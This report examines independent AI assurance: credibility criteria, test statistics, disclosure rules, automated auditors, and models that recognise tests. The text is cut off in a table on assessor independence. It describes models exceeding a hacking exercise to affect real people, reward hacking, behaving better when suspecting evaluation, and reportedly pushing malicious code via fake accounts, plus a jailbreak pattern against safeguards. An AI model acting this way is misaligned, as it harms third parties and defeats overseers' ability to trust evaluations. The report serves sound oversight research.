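# Independent AI assurance: what makes it credible and whether audits and certificates change outcomes

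## What independent AI assurance is and which criteria have been proposed for it

In independent AI assurance, someone other than the developer or user of an AI system checks claims about that system or the organisation behind it. A software vendor may claim that its hiring tool treats men and women alike. A company that trains a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, may claim that its safeguards keep the model from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Other people have to decide whether to buy, insure or permit these systems, and few of them can test the claims themselves.

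AI assurance borrows from financial auditing, product certification and safety engineering, and its terms are still loosely defined. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) calls it an emerging field. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a nonprofit in Washington, uses "third-party AI assessment" to cover several related practices in which outsiders assess, evaluate, audit or verify AI systems. *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* (Bogen, 2025) argues that loose definitions allow "checkbox compliance", which looks rigorous but ignores the real risks.

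### Terms and roles

*Assurance* is the whole process of gathering evidence about a claim and giving other people a reasoned opinion on it. An *audit* is a structured check of a system or organisation against stated criteria, and it ends in findings. An *evaluation*, which is narrower, tests how a model or system behaves. For example, running ten thousand CVs through a hiring tool and counting who gets an interview is an evaluation. The count can serve as evidence in an audit, but someone still has to judge whether the CVs resembled real ones, whether the tested version is the one on sale, and whether the result is good enough.

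*Certification* is a formal statement by an outside body that something meets a named standard. *Accreditation* is approval of the certifier by another body, which checks the certifier's competence and impartiality. A buyer who receives a certificate therefore has reason to ask about the certifier as well as the product.

In every assurance, one party makes a claim, a second assesses it, and a third relies on the assessor's opinion. For the hiring tool, these might be the vendor, an auditing firm and a hospital group that wants to buy it. For a frontier model, the relying party is harder to identify, because regulators, insurers, business customers and the public may all rely on an opinion that none of them commissioned.

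In a first-party check, developers examine their own product. In a second-party check, the customer does it, as when the hospital group tries the tool on last year's applications before signing. In a third-party check, the assessor is neither developer nor customer. Developers have full access to the product but also the most reason to want a good result. Customers want accurate results before they buy, but perhaps less so afterwards, when a bad result would expose them to legal liability. Third-party assessors are more independent but usually have less access. Bogen, whose team sorted hundreds of assessment methods by scope and independence, describes the choice among them as a trade-off between access and credibility.

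An assessor can be a third party without being independent. Independence means having no financial interests, ties or shared blind spots that would bias the finding, and an outside firm can have all three. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) says that safety claims about AI rest entirely on tests run by the companies themselves or by outside vendors they pick. This slightly overstates the case, since OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* also describes testing partnerships with government institutes in the United States and Britain. Still, the party making the claim generally chooses who checks it, and most of the proposals below try to change that arrangement or at least limit its effects.

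### From a claimed property to a verified one

A *claimed property* is what a developer says about a system, while a *verified property* is what someone else has confirmed with evidence. The two can differ widely. In a hypothetical case, a hospital group is considering a tool to help it hire nurses and porters. The tool reads job applications and decides who gets an interview, and the vendor's brochure describes it as "fair".

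A vendor's claim that its hiring tool is "fair" can mean more than one thing. Suppose that 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and the vendor counts 500 of the men and 375 of the women as qualified. The tool advances 400 of the men and 300 of the women, all of them from the qualified groups. The vendor can call this fair because the tool advanced 80 per cent of the qualified applicants of each sex. Yet a woman who applies has only three-quarters of a man's chance of an interview. Both calculations are correct, and the word "fair" does not specify which of them the vendor has promised. It also does not specify who decided which applicants were qualified. If the vendor took that label from its customers' past hiring decisions, any prejudice in those decisions is built into the first calculation.

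Now suppose the vendor specifies what it means, promising equal interview rates within a small margin, and hires a consultancy to confirm this. The same consultancy designed the vendor's compliance programme last year and hopes to win the contract again next year. Even if its staff are honest, they will be slow to find fault with a programme they built, and a harsh report would lose them a client.

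The hospital group objects, and an assessor with no such ties takes over. The vendor gives this assessor a demonstration and a sample of 200 applications that the vendor has picked. It withholds the logs showing how the tool treated real applicants at other employers, citing customer confidentiality. The assessor can truthfully report that the sample showed no disparity, but this finding has little bearing on the promise because the assessor couldn't see the evidence that could have contradicted it.

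Suppose, finally, that the logs arrive and the assessor finds that the tool rejects women returning from a career break much more often than other applicants. The vendor receives the report, files it, and puts an "independently audited" badge on its website, but changes nothing. The hospital group's contract gives it no right to read the report, and no remedy even if it could. Every earlier step worked, yet applicants are no better off than they would have been without the audit.

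Assurance can fail because the claim is vague, the assessor is not independent, the assessor cannot get the evidence, or nobody acts on the findings. Fixing one of these problems does not make up for the others. For example, an assessor with full access to a system's logs cannot judge whether the system is fair without a definition of fairness.

An assessor who properly verifies a property may have confirmed only an *output*, meaning what the system does in a test or what a process produces. The hospital group and its applicants care about the *outcome*, meaning the effect on people once the system is in use. Recruiters who overrule the tool's ranking can make that effect much better or worse than the test suggested. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) found many resources for evaluating AI but few that cover both the process of designing and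 deploying a system and the outcomes that follow.

### The economic reason for outside checks

George Akerlof's 1970 paper *The Market for "Lemons"* is the usual starting point for the economics. Akerlof wrote about used cars, whose sellers know how good they are while buyers do not. In his example, put here in dollars, cars range evenly in quality, from worthless to worth $2,000 to their owners. Buyers would value any given car at 50% more than its owner does, so every car could be sold at a price that leaves both sides better off. If the going price is $1,000, only owners whose cars are worth less than that to them will sell. The average car on offer is then worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer, so no sensible buyer pays $1,000 for it. If the price falls to $750, the better cars leave the market, and the average car still on offer is worth about $563 to a buyer. The same thing happens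 at every price, so trade collapses.

Software vendors are in a similar position. Careful testing for bias costs money, but a vendor can call its product fair without doing any. A buyer who cannot tell careful vendors from careless ones will not pay extra for careful testing. A credible outside check lets buyers identify the careful vendors. Akerlof listed guarantees, brand names and licensing among the institutions that arise to deal with this problem.

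The argument holds only if the check is harder for bad products to pass than for good ones. If vendors can shop around for a lenient assessor, buyers face the lemons problem again, because they cannot tell rigorous certificates from lenient ones. Accreditation exists to prevent this. The British government frames the problem in the same way in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), which has a chapter on interventions to support a high-quality assurance market.

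Akerlof's reasoning also concerns buyers, and job applicants do not buy hiring tools. A hospital group that buys one might be content with a tool that is cheap, quick and biased. When the harm falls on people outside the sale, buyers' demand for assurance will not protect them, so the case for an outside check has to rest on law or a public duty.

### Three proposals and a rejoinder

Most of the many published criteria for a credible check fall under four headings, which correspond to the four sources of the gap. *Measurability* means that someone can tie the claim to an observation and a threshold that could show it false. *Independence* has the meaning given above. *Auditability* means that an outsider has the records and access needed to check the claim. *Accountability* means that someone must answer for the findings, and for a wrong opinion about them. These headings organize the proposals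 but are not an agreed standard. Regulators are still working out parts of the question. For example, the EU's AI Office held a workshop on how qualified and how independent outside evaluators of the riskiest general-purpose models should be, and the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results.

#### The AAA principles

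In an early proposal, *Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits* (2021), Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues set out three principles: prospective risk assessments, an audit trail, and adherence to the rules of each jurisdiction. The team, which came from universities, NASA, the reinsurer Swiss Re and elsewhere, focused on life-critical automation such as aircraft, cars, medical devices and trading systems. They cited a survey of 84 sets of AI principles, of which 73 mentioned transparency and 68 mentioned justice and fairness, and judged that such principles gave little practical help to people who build or run systems.

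Under the first principle, developers and operators list a system's risks, and the steps they have taken to reduce them, before deploying it. They take feedback from the people it affects and revise the assessment as the system learns and earlier assumptions no longer hold. The audit trail is modeled on the flight recorder. The system logs what it did and in what circumstances, so that investigators can reconstruct a failure or near miss. Under the proposal, anonymized versions of this data would have to be made public, which is more than aviation requires. Adherence covers local and industry-specific law, and an oversight board for each industry would rule on doubtful cases that audits uncover.

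To make the three principles enforceable, Falco and colleagues wanted a process that turns laws, guidelines and best practice into binary audit rules, which a system either meets or does not. Their precedent was financial audit. They recount that American regulators made listed companies adopt common accounting principles within 18 months of their introduction in 1973, and they describe audited accounts as trustworthy ever since, "with the exception of malfeasance and fraud (like Enron 2001)". That is a large exception, since fraud is among the things readers of accounts most want an auditor to catch. The three principles also focus heavily on the system and its records, and none of them sets a rule about the auditor's own ties, even though the framework's title refers to independence.

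#### CDT's warnings

By September 2026, debate had shifted from whether to have outside checks to how to avoid bad ones. A companion overview from CDT, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), covers state and federal legislation, executive actions and industry proposals in the United States. Some of these measures would require audits of particular uses. Others would create independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that certify models against specific claims or requirements. Still others would set up a single testing entity or place outsiders inside AI companies.

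*Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), proposes criteria to guard against three failures. An assessment scheme can miss the most important mechanisms of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. CDT's example is a 2021 New York City law that requires outside audits of automated hiring tools, but whose scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. CDT's concern starts with the choice of what to assess and for whose benefit, which comes before questions about the audit trail or the auditor's conflicts of interest.

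#### OpenAI's seven principles

OpenAI published its own list on 22 September 2026, in a document by Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with external safety experts. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, the rest of the list depends on two definitions. A *safety claim* is a specific assertion about a model that bears on its safety and that evidence can test. Whoever makes the claim should state the risks and conditions it covers, its assumptions and its limits. "Our model is safe" does not meet that definition. "With its filters on, this version does not give novices the missing steps of these listed procedures, assuming they cannot retrain it" comes much closer. A *safety case* combines such claims into one structured argument that the company adequately manages the risks of a given activity. It must include the assumptions, uncertainties and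 any remaining risk.

These definitions are more exact than most of what preceded them, but safety cases of this kind do not yet fully exist. Six days later, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI called such safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

The company wants outsiders to work in four areas. They would examine the safety cases, covering training, testing and both internal and external deployment. They would attack the safeguards with grey-box access, which means access to some internals or safeguards but not to everything. They would audit OpenAI's own tests for dangerous capabilities and for misaligned behaviour, and they would investigate critical incidents. The seven principles govern how that work should run. Darth Sahara (2026), in *OpenAI предложила правила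 внешнего аудита безопасности своих моделей*, a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, lists them in substance as follows:

1. a scope agreed in advance, with safety claims on record
2. access to data in proportion to the task, within limits that protect intellectual property
3. a transparent method
4. proven expertise and independence on the assessors' part
5. protection of confidential information
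6. practical recommendations for fixing weaknesses
7. responsible practice in publishing reports

In its piece on shared standards, OpenAI says it wants assessments to disclose which system the assessors tested, what tools the model had, how they drew out its capabilities, what resources they used and how they checked the results. Constantin reports that developers would get time to fix problems before a report is published and could request redactions.

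#### The evaluators' conditions

Four days before OpenAI's document appeared, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). This open letter, which has more than 100 signatories, covers outside evaluators who work inside a frontier company. The signatories want evaluators to keep full editorial control and to disclose and reduce conflicts of interest. They say a frontier company should not own or govern the evaluating organisation, have other significant business with it, or make any payment to it depend on the findings. They also want companies to host several organisations at once and let them say openly where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.

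| Proposal | Independence | Measurability | Auditability | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA principles, Falco and colleagues | An outside auditor; no separate principle on the auditor's ties | Binary rules: compliant or non-compliant | Flight-recorder logs; public, anonymous incident data | Sector boards rule on doubtful cases |
| Warnings of the Center for Democracy and Technology | Assessment should not end up shielding companies | Scope has to reach the risks and harms that matter most | Indirect: assessors can miss a mechanism of risk they cannot see | The test is whether companies behave differently and people are safer |
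| Seven principles, Darth Sahara on OpenAI | Proven independence and expertise | Safety claims on record; transparent method | Access in proportion to the task | Recommendations for fixes; publication after time to repair |
| Minimum conditions, AI Evaluator Forum | No ownership, no other significant business, no pay tied to findings | Openness about methods | Openness about the access evaluators had | Full editorial control; public disagreement |

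Two other schemes apply across the table's entries. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses four AI Assurance Levels to grade how much confidence an audit deserves, and the Digital Trust Council has five requirements relevant to certificates.

### Where the proposals disagree

The sharpest dispute is over redaction. OpenAI would let developers ask for passages to be removed from a report, while the evaluators insist on full editorial control. In principle the two are compatible, because an assessor who may refuse a request still controls the text, but the important question is who decides after a refusal. Anthropic has partly answered it in its arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models. According to Neely (2026), in *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)*, Anthropic cannot veto publication and can require redactions only in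 categories fixed beforehand, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Neely cautions that Anthropic still decides what falls into those categories, but readers would at least learn that the assessor objected. All of this differs considerably from the practice a year earlier, when OpenAI told a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it reported outside testers' findings in its own publications "where possible and relevant".

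The proposals also differ on who decides what assessors examine. Under OpenAI's principles, an assessment starts from the developer's claims and a scope agreed in advance. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' own association, also describes outside assessment as a way to "confirm" claims, "where appropriate". An assessor who only confirms claims will have nothing to report about a danger that no claim covers, which is close to what CDT fears. *OpenAI defende avaliações independentes da segurança da IA* (Pires, 2026) reports that OpenAI goes further than the Forum and wants assessors to challenge its assumptions and look for risks it may have missed. A narrower agreed scope would leave them less room to do this.

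The pass-or-fail rules of the AAA framework suit a regulator or an insurer, who needs to know whether a system may operate. They work poorly when the question is how much risk remains, which a safety case can at least address. But an assessor will find it much harder to fail a long argument full of stated uncertainties. Someone has to specify in advance which findings would make the safety case fail, or the developer can respond to each adverse finding by adding to the argument.

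Whether a developer has kept a promise of access can depend on how the promise was worded. In November 2026 OpenAI named four organisations as its first on-site assessors. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed, but thought the programme plausibly met the looser commitments of the White House accord that leading developers had signed. The wording in the seven principles, "access in proportion to the task", would be even easier to satisfy, unless someone other than the developer decides how much access a task needs.

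Everyone who drafts these texts has something at stake in them. Developers gain from agreed scope, confidentiality and time to fix problems, but a clause that suits them may still be reasonable because they have trade secrets and security to protect. Firms that already hold accreditation would gain customers from a rule that requires it. Desai (2026), who runs Schellman, a seller of accredited AI assurance, says in *Schellman CEO* that the White House accord has a "giant loophole" and asks who audits the AI auditors. Evaluators gain from rules that bring them access and work, and they write rules about their own conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that the employment check in the AI Evaluator Forum's longer independence standard overlooks recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers at the companies under evaluation.

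## Turning a developer's claim into something that can be measured

The hiring vendor's word "fair" was too vague to test, and promises about safety often have the same fault. Suppose a company sells a chat assistant with a filter that should stop it from helping with crimes, and its website promises "robust safeguards". If an assessor gets some dangerous requests past the filter, the company can reply that robust never meant perfect. Someone has to rewrite the promise before testing starts, in four steps:

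1. Name the system and its version, the conditions of use and the property. "The assistant" could mean the bare model or the model plus its filters, in this month's version or last month's. The conditions include who is asking, in what language and with which tools switched on.
2. Choose an indicator, which is something an observer can count. For a hiring tool it might be women's interview rate divided by men's, a version of what New York City calls the impact ratio. For the filter it might be the share of harmful requests that get a usable answer. The claim then has to define "harmful" and "usable" well enough that two people marking the same answer would usually agree.
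3. Set the threshold, the number of tests and the marking rules before testing. A company that has already seen a failure rate of 1.8% will find reasons why 2% was always the sensible limit.
4. State what result would refute the claim, and what result would leave it undecided.

The promise might now read: "With its filters on, version 4.1 of the assistant, as the public uses it in English, gives a usable answer to fewer than 1% of harmful requests." This claim could be false, and the assessor can work out how much testing it would take to find out.

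### How many tests a 1% claim needs

If the safeguard fails on exactly 1% of harmful requests, the claim is just barely false. The safeguard then has a 99% chance of stopping any one request and, if the tests are independent, a 0.99ⁿ chance of stopping all of *n* requests. The assessor wants the latter to be at most 5%, so that a safeguard this bad would rarely pass every test. Solving 0.99ⁿ = 0.05 gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1, so the assessor needs 299 tests.

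For a small failure rate *p*, the number of tests *n* is about 3/*p*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and that of 1 − *p* is about −*p*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A claimed failure rate of 1% needs about 300 tests without a failure, and a claimed rate of 0.1% needs about 3,000.

The "95% confidence" that assessors attach to such a result means that a safeguard with a failure rate of 1% or more would pass at most one time in twenty. It is not the probability that this particular safeguard is good, which also depends on how common good safeguards are.

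The assessor can still support the claim if the safeguard fails a few times, but this takes more tests. If the true failure rate is 1%, the assessor should expect *m* = *n*/100 failures in *n* tests, and the chance of three or fewer is close to e⁻ᵐ(1 + *m* + *m*²/2 + *m*³/6). This falls to 5% when *m* is about 7.75, so the assessor needs about 775 tests. Three failures in 775 tests is an observed rate of only 0.39%, so the safeguard has to do much better than 1% in the test to support a claim of "under 1%".

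The larger test is less likely to reject a good product. A safeguard that fails on 0.1% of requests, a tenth of the promised limit, still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 tests. With 775 tests and three failures allowed, it passes 99% of the time. The larger test also illustrates the fourth step. Three or fewer failures would support the claim. Fourteen or more would refute it, because a safeguard that just met the limit would have less than a 5% chance of failing that many times. Four to thirteen failures would leave the claim unresolved, and the company could not advertise it as verified.

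The assessor has to choose one of these plans and keep to it. Suppose she starts with 299 tests, extends to the 473 required when one failure occurs, and keeps extending in the same way for up to three failures. A safeguard that fails on exactly 1% of requests would then pass about 11% of the time, more than twice the stated error rate.

Most public test sets are large enough to support a claim that a safeguard's failure rate is below 1%, but too small for a 0.1% claim. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compares eight of them. Seven have the 299 prompts needed for a 1% claim, but a 0.1% claim would need more than 2,995, and the largest set has 2,100. On StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts, a safeguard that fails once in a thousand requests would have a 73% chance of showing no failures. When a test finds no failures, laboratories could at least report the upper limit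 on the failure rate that the result supports, which requires no further testing. For 520 prompts, that limit is 0.57%, or about one request in 174.

### Similar test items and determined attackers

All of this assumes that the tests are independent, and often they aren't. Suppose the assessor writes 30 harmful requests and uses a language model to produce ten versions of each. If the filter treats all ten versions of a request alike, her 300 tests count as only 30, and finding no failures rules out only failure rates above 9.5%. Usually the effective number of tests is somewhere between 30 and 300. Survey statisticians estimate it by dividing the number of tests by 1 + (*k* − 1)*r*, where *k* is the size of each group and *r* is the correlation within it. With ten versions and a correlation of 0.5, her 300 tests count as about 55, and the upper limit on the failure rate is a little over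 5%.

Varied wording also matters because a model's answers can depend heavily on how a question is phrased. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether 17 text models would identify themselves as AI when asked. The phrasing of the question explained 26–37% of the variation in the answers, while the choice of model explained only 10–18%. An assessor who writes every request in her own style may therefore get a precise estimate of how the filter responds to that style, but not to other people's.

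An attacker who keeps sending independent requests to a filter with a 1% failure rate has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and a 95% chance in 299. A skilled attacker can do better by learning from each refusal. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how AISI's experts attacked the safeguards of its model GPT-5.5. They found a single pattern that drew forbidden cybersecurity content from the model across all the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied, then built software to apply it repeatedly. An average failure rate measured on plain requests is a poor guide to how well safeguards will withstand such an attack.

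A claim about attackers therefore needs a different indicator, such as how much skill, time and money it takes to break the safeguard. "Five experts with two weeks and $10,000 of computing did not find a general way through" is a testable claim. However, it cannot be converted into a percentage, and another expert might still find a way through.

### Whether the test measures the property named

An assessor can get the statistics right and still measure the wrong thing. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test result is evidence about the property in the claim. The term comes from psychology, where researchers cannot observe a trait such as extraversion directly, so their conclusions depend on whether the questionnaire measures it.

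If every test request contains a word like "bomb", a filter that blocks a list of words will pass, but a criminal who writes politely about "energetic materials" will still get an answer. If the assessor counts only refusals, an assistant that refuses everything gets a perfect score, so she also needs to count how many harmless requests it turns away. If she marks an answer as safe because it opens with a warning, she may miss a recipe that follows it. And if her marking catches only 80% of the real failures, she needs 375 tests instead of 300.

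For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 published benchmarks for language models. About 78% of the articles defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were of contested concepts such as "harmlessness". Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and only 53% gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure. The articles come from academic conferences and date from 2024 or earlier, so professional assessors may do better now. But assessors often use these benchmarks, and a well-known benchmark doesn't necessarily test the claim a developer is making.

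Bean and colleagues recommend precisely defining the property being measured, listing what the definition leaves out, and testing separately for skills that could distort the score. They also want test items that represent the whole range of the task. One of their examples is a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. The exam uses numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it would not predict how well the model handles large numbers.

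A common mistake is to test a model and then make a claim about a product. In the summer of 2026 AISI gave Claude Mythos 5, a model from Anthropic, a simulated hacking exercise with a live internet connection. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. It ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. This is a sensible way to learn how the model behaves without those safeguards, but it cannot show how often a customer of the protected product would see such behaviour. The reverse mistake is just as easy to make, because a product that passes with its filters on may contain a model that would do great harm if someone stole it and ran it without the filters.

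### What an evaluation report has to disclose

OpenAI's May 2026 playbook gives the detail behind the shorter list of disclosures in the company's later piece on shared standards. OpenAI begins by observing that assessors used to test models as chatbots, by asking a question and judging the answer. Models now work through long tasks with tools, and the result depends heavily on the *harness*, the software that gives the model its instructions, tools and memory and lets it retry.

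OpenAI distinguishes three kinds of claim, each needing its own set-up. To find out what a model can do, evaluators should use the strongest harness and largest budget that a capable user would plausibly have. To compare two models, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same. To test a safeguard, they should attack it as strongly as the kind of attacker in question credibly could. Reports should disclose the items in the table below, which is filled in for the imaginary filter.

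| Item | Entry for the filter test |
|---|---|
| The claim | How well the safeguard works; not what the model can do, and not how it compares with rivals |
| Content of the test | 775 harmful requests, sorted by type of crime, and how the assessor chose them |
| System tested | Version 4.1, both filters on, web search off, standard reasoning setting |
| Resources | One attempt per request; total computing cost |
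| Elicitation (how the testers drew the behaviour out) | Plain requests, with no rewording after a refusal |
| Validity checks | How many answers a second person marked; how many test items turned out to be faulty; signs that the model recognised the test |

The playbook's examples show how much these details can change a result. In one set of AISI hacking tests, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million. OpenAI wants evaluators to present such a score as a lower limit on the model's ability. In another example, METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from *reward hacking*, or exploiting a flaw in the task or the scoring to get credit without doing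 the work. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

Besides reward hacking, evaluators should look for refusals that hide an ability, answers to test questions the model has already seen, tasks nobody could solve, and deliberate underperformance. These checks can raise or lower a score, so a report that omits them is hard to interpret even when its numbers are accurate.

Parts of the playbook suit OpenAI. Under it, evaluators should run at least a baseline through Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent, on the grounds that users are likely to work that way. Disclosure is subject to "any security or confidentiality concerns", and, as with redactions, it is unclear who decides what qualifies. The playbook also leaves open how outsiders should test for misaligned behaviour, which is harder to define than ability. But most of the list would make it harder for a developer to hide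 problems, and buyers can use it as a checklist regardless of who wrote it.

### Automated auditors and what they have read

Assessors increasingly use language models to run the tests, which makes the harness even more important. In Petri, a widely used auditing tool, an auditor model invents a scenario and plays the user and the computer environment, a target model acts in that scenario, and a judge model scores the target's behaviour. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (October 2026) asked whether the score changes with the material available to the auditor model.

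They paired two auditors, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, with two targets, Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. All the scenarios involved coding, and they looked for three behaviours: obeying harmful instructions mixed in with harmless ones, reward hacking on impossible tasks, and sycophancy, here meaning support for a bad code change under pressure from the user. The auditor was given no extra material, a real codebase for inspiration, or transcripts of the target's past performance on a related benchmark. They ran each combination 20 times, and a panel of three judge models scored each run from 1 to 10.

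With Grok as the auditor, adding the codebase cut the average reward-hacking score from 4.8 to 1.3 for one target and from 3.9 to 1.8 for the other. With GPT-5.6 as the auditor, scores were near the bottom of the scale with or without the codebase. The transcripts raised scores in all four auditor-target pairs, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. But giving the auditors only the abstract of the benchmark's paper, without the transcripts, produced most of the same rise. The abstract's description of the cheating seems to have affected the scores more than the transcripts did.

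If a developer had promised an average score below 2 for reward hacking, both of Grok's targets would have failed without the codebase and passed with it. It isn't clear which result is more accurate. The scores with the codebase may be too low because it made the auditor less inventive, or the scores without it may be too high because the targets cheat more when the work doesn't look real.

Slater and colleagues found no consistent effect on harmful compliance or sycophancy. In a second set of reward-hacking scenarios, the transcripts made no difference, although the codebase again lowered scores in three of the four pairs. No human checked the judges' marks. The modest practical lesson is to try several auditor models first, then hold the auditor, its reading material and the threshold fixed.

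### Models that suspect a test

Models may behave better or worse when the work looks like a test, which could affect any evaluation in which the model can tell the difference. An early study, covered in The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, used 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets and found that leading models were surprisingly good at telling tests from real conversations.

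AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) covers how easily overseers can catch a misbehaving AI system by reading its actions and written reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude in the technical paper behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than they expected. A Chinese news account of AISI's findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that in one pre-release test Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

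A model can consider whether it is being tested without acting on the thought. Anthropic examined the internals of Mythos 5.2 for cases where the model did act on it, and linked test-awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives almost no estimate of how much test-awareness shifted those choices or in which direction. Readers cannot correct for the effect without that estimate.

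Two experiments from November 2026 tested whether models behave differently when told about an evaluation. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, telling them that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating dropped from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI compared six models in safety tests and in similar real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was under evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for substantially raised its scores if the stated purpose was correct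 and lowered them if it was wrong. The two findings may be compatible, since peralice's line also hinted at what the benchmark measured.

Passing a test is weaker evidence of safety if unsafe models can recognise the test, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose half of all models are safe, and that a safe model passes a certain test 95% of the time and an unsafe one 20% of the time. A model that passes then has an 83% chance of being safe. If unsafe models recognise the test half the time and always pass when they do, they pass 60% of the time overall, and a model that passes has only a 61% chance of being safe. Failing the test remains strong evidence of a problem, because the chance that a failing model is unsafe drops only from 94% to 89%.

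AISI's researchers treat failures in much this way. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that during the hacking exercise the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to think nothing is real. Hsu and Arnesen's result suggests some caution here too, because a model that misreads a test's purpose may fail it and still behave well in use.

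Experts disagree about what a passed test shows. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found newer models better behaved than Mythos 5, but differ on whether the cause was improved training or the models' awareness of being tested. Neither of two earlier Claude models spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research in AISI's tests, but AISI said it could not rule out that they had noticed they were being evaluated.

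A model's behaviour can depend on the tester's identity. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues found that some models reason more often, and can be less suspicious of potentially harmful requests, when the user appears to be a known AI researcher. Some software shows the model the user's email address, so an assessor who wants to know how the model treats the public should not log in under her own name. Jacob Steinhardt, one of the researchers, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the effects were small on average. He also said that older models sometimes wrote that they had recognised the user, but newer ones no longer do. A transcript with no sign of suspicion is therefore weak evidence that the model was not suspicious.

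Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that assessors need to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt replied that random samples of real use won't reveal new problems before they happen. Both are right, so an assessor with access to records of real use should compare them with test results. An assessor with only test results can still report how many runs showed signs that the model recognised a possible test, and give the failure rate separately for those runs.

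### Properties that resist measurement

A sceptic could object that measurement helps least with the claims that matter most. It is much harder to measure whether a model has good intentions, or will stay under human control in a situation nobody has foreseen, than to count blocked requests. A developer can therefore give precise answers to many small questions without answering the large one. Specialists share this concern. Osborne and Barez (2026) argue in *Flying blind into the AI age* that better tools for measuring the safety of advanced AI are urgently needed. In *How we measure alignment* (2026), OpenAI describes three methods (fixed tests, monitoring of training and use, and audits that actively try to provoke bad behaviour) and explains where each falls short.

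No test can currently establish that a frontier model is "aligned", and an assessor should refuse to certify that it is. A narrower claim can still be honest and useful. A developer might say, "In 400 simulated runs across 12 scenarios, this version never sabotaged the work. It showed suspicion of a test in 240 of them, and we don't know whether it would behave the same way in real use." By the rule of three, 400 clean runs would put the sabotage rate below 0.75%. But if runs of the same scenario nearly always turn out alike, the developer has something closer to 12 tests, and the limit rises to about 22%. This result is much weaker than "aligned", but a regulator can do more with it, such as ask for 100 scenarios.

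The developer may turn the narrow claim back into the broad one when writing a sales page. To prevent this, the developer should state the exclusions in the same sentence as the result, and the assessor should allow the developer to quote her only on that condition.

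## Choosing an assessor who is independent

An assessor can insist on conditions like that only if she doesn't depend on the developer. Fees are the most familiar form of dependence, but an assessor who takes no fee may still need the developer's permission for her next project, hope for a job there, or use the developer's model for her analysis. Nearly all assessors will tell a buyer that they are independent. Asking about each tie separately works better, because most ties leave evidence that an outsider can look for.

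| Tie to the developer | How it can bend the finding | Sign to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | A harsh report costs the assessor income | The developer's share of the assessor's revenue, counting free computing and discounts; a fee too low to cover the work |
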